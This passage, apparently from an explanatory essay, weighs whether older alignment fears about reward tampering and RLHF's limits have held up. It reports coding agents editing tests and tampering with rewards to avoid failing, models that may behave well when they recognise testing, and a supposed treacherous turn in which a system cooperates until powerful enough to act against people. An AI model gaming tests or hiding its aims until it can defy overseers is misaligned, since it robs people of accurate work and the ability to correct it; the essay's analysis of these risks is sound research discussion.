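The older fears may have been about a kind of training that hadn't arrived yet. The 2016 example of a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess closely resembles an agent that edits a test to avoid failing it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues weren't sure that agents would tamper with their rewards in practice, because careful software design might prevent it. Agents did tamper, and Thaman's precautions prevented most of the cheating, so both parts of that assessment hold up well.

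Christiano's error also looks smaller than it did in 2023, when he wrote that reinforcement learning might still become more important. Someone later asked whether reasoning models meant he had been less wrong than he thought. The studies of cheating show that longer training brought back some of the problems he feared, but they can't fully answer that question because they don't show whether reinforcement learning now takes most of the computing power.

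The fears may instead have been exaggerated, because assistants remained largely usable even after developers added this training. The exploits were mostly crude shortcuts that a human programmer would recognize, and some very capable models rarely used them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple also found current models more aligned than he had expected, though he still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% or more.

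These readings conflict less than they seem to, since the first concerns what causes failures and the second concerns how bad they have been so far. The evidence for the first is strong in coding, where most of the studies took place. The evidence about severity is weaker because researchers designed many of these tests to encourage cheating, so the cheating rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

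### Was success with weak models always expected?

Some alignment researchers say the success of RLHF should hardly change anyone's mind. They always expected it to work on weak models, and to fail once systems understood their own situation, pursued goals over long periods and acted in ways people couldn't evaluate. The danger they see is a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is powerful enough to act against people. They don't expect such a system to fail by taking instructions too literally, because it would know what people meant.

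This view has some support in Christiano's March 2018 post, where he assumed that a system could become good at earning approval and still be dangerous. But one researcher recalled thinking in 2019 that a model as well behaved as GPT-4 might require debate or some other more elaborate method, and being surprised when fairly simple RLHF was enough.

The main reply is that "it will fail eventually" leaves out when. Anyone who gave RLHF some chance of failing by now should become more optimistic if it hasn't. Suppose someone considers two theories equally likely. In the first, RLHF keeps working far beyond today's models. In the second, it breaks down at some point, with a 50% chance of having done so already. If it hasn't, the probability of the first theory rises from 50% to 67%. If the second theory gave only a 10% chance of failure by now, the probability rises to just 53%. So "we always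 expected this" can be a good argument, but only for people who already considered early failure unlikely. One defender of the argument admitted that they hadn't recorded such estimates for particular levels of capability.

If RLHF works up to roughly human-level systems, those systems might help researchers align stronger ones. Skeptics answer that this depends on the helper systems being trustworthy, and that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of trustworthiness as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

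Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 experiments and the 2018 list of challenges, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. *Alignment is not solved* explains that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods depend on this. Automatic tests can replace human judgment only where a reliable test exists. Leike reports that his team focused for much of 2025 on overseeing AI systems on hard tasks without clear answers, but made little progress. The team's best guess was that the tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning.
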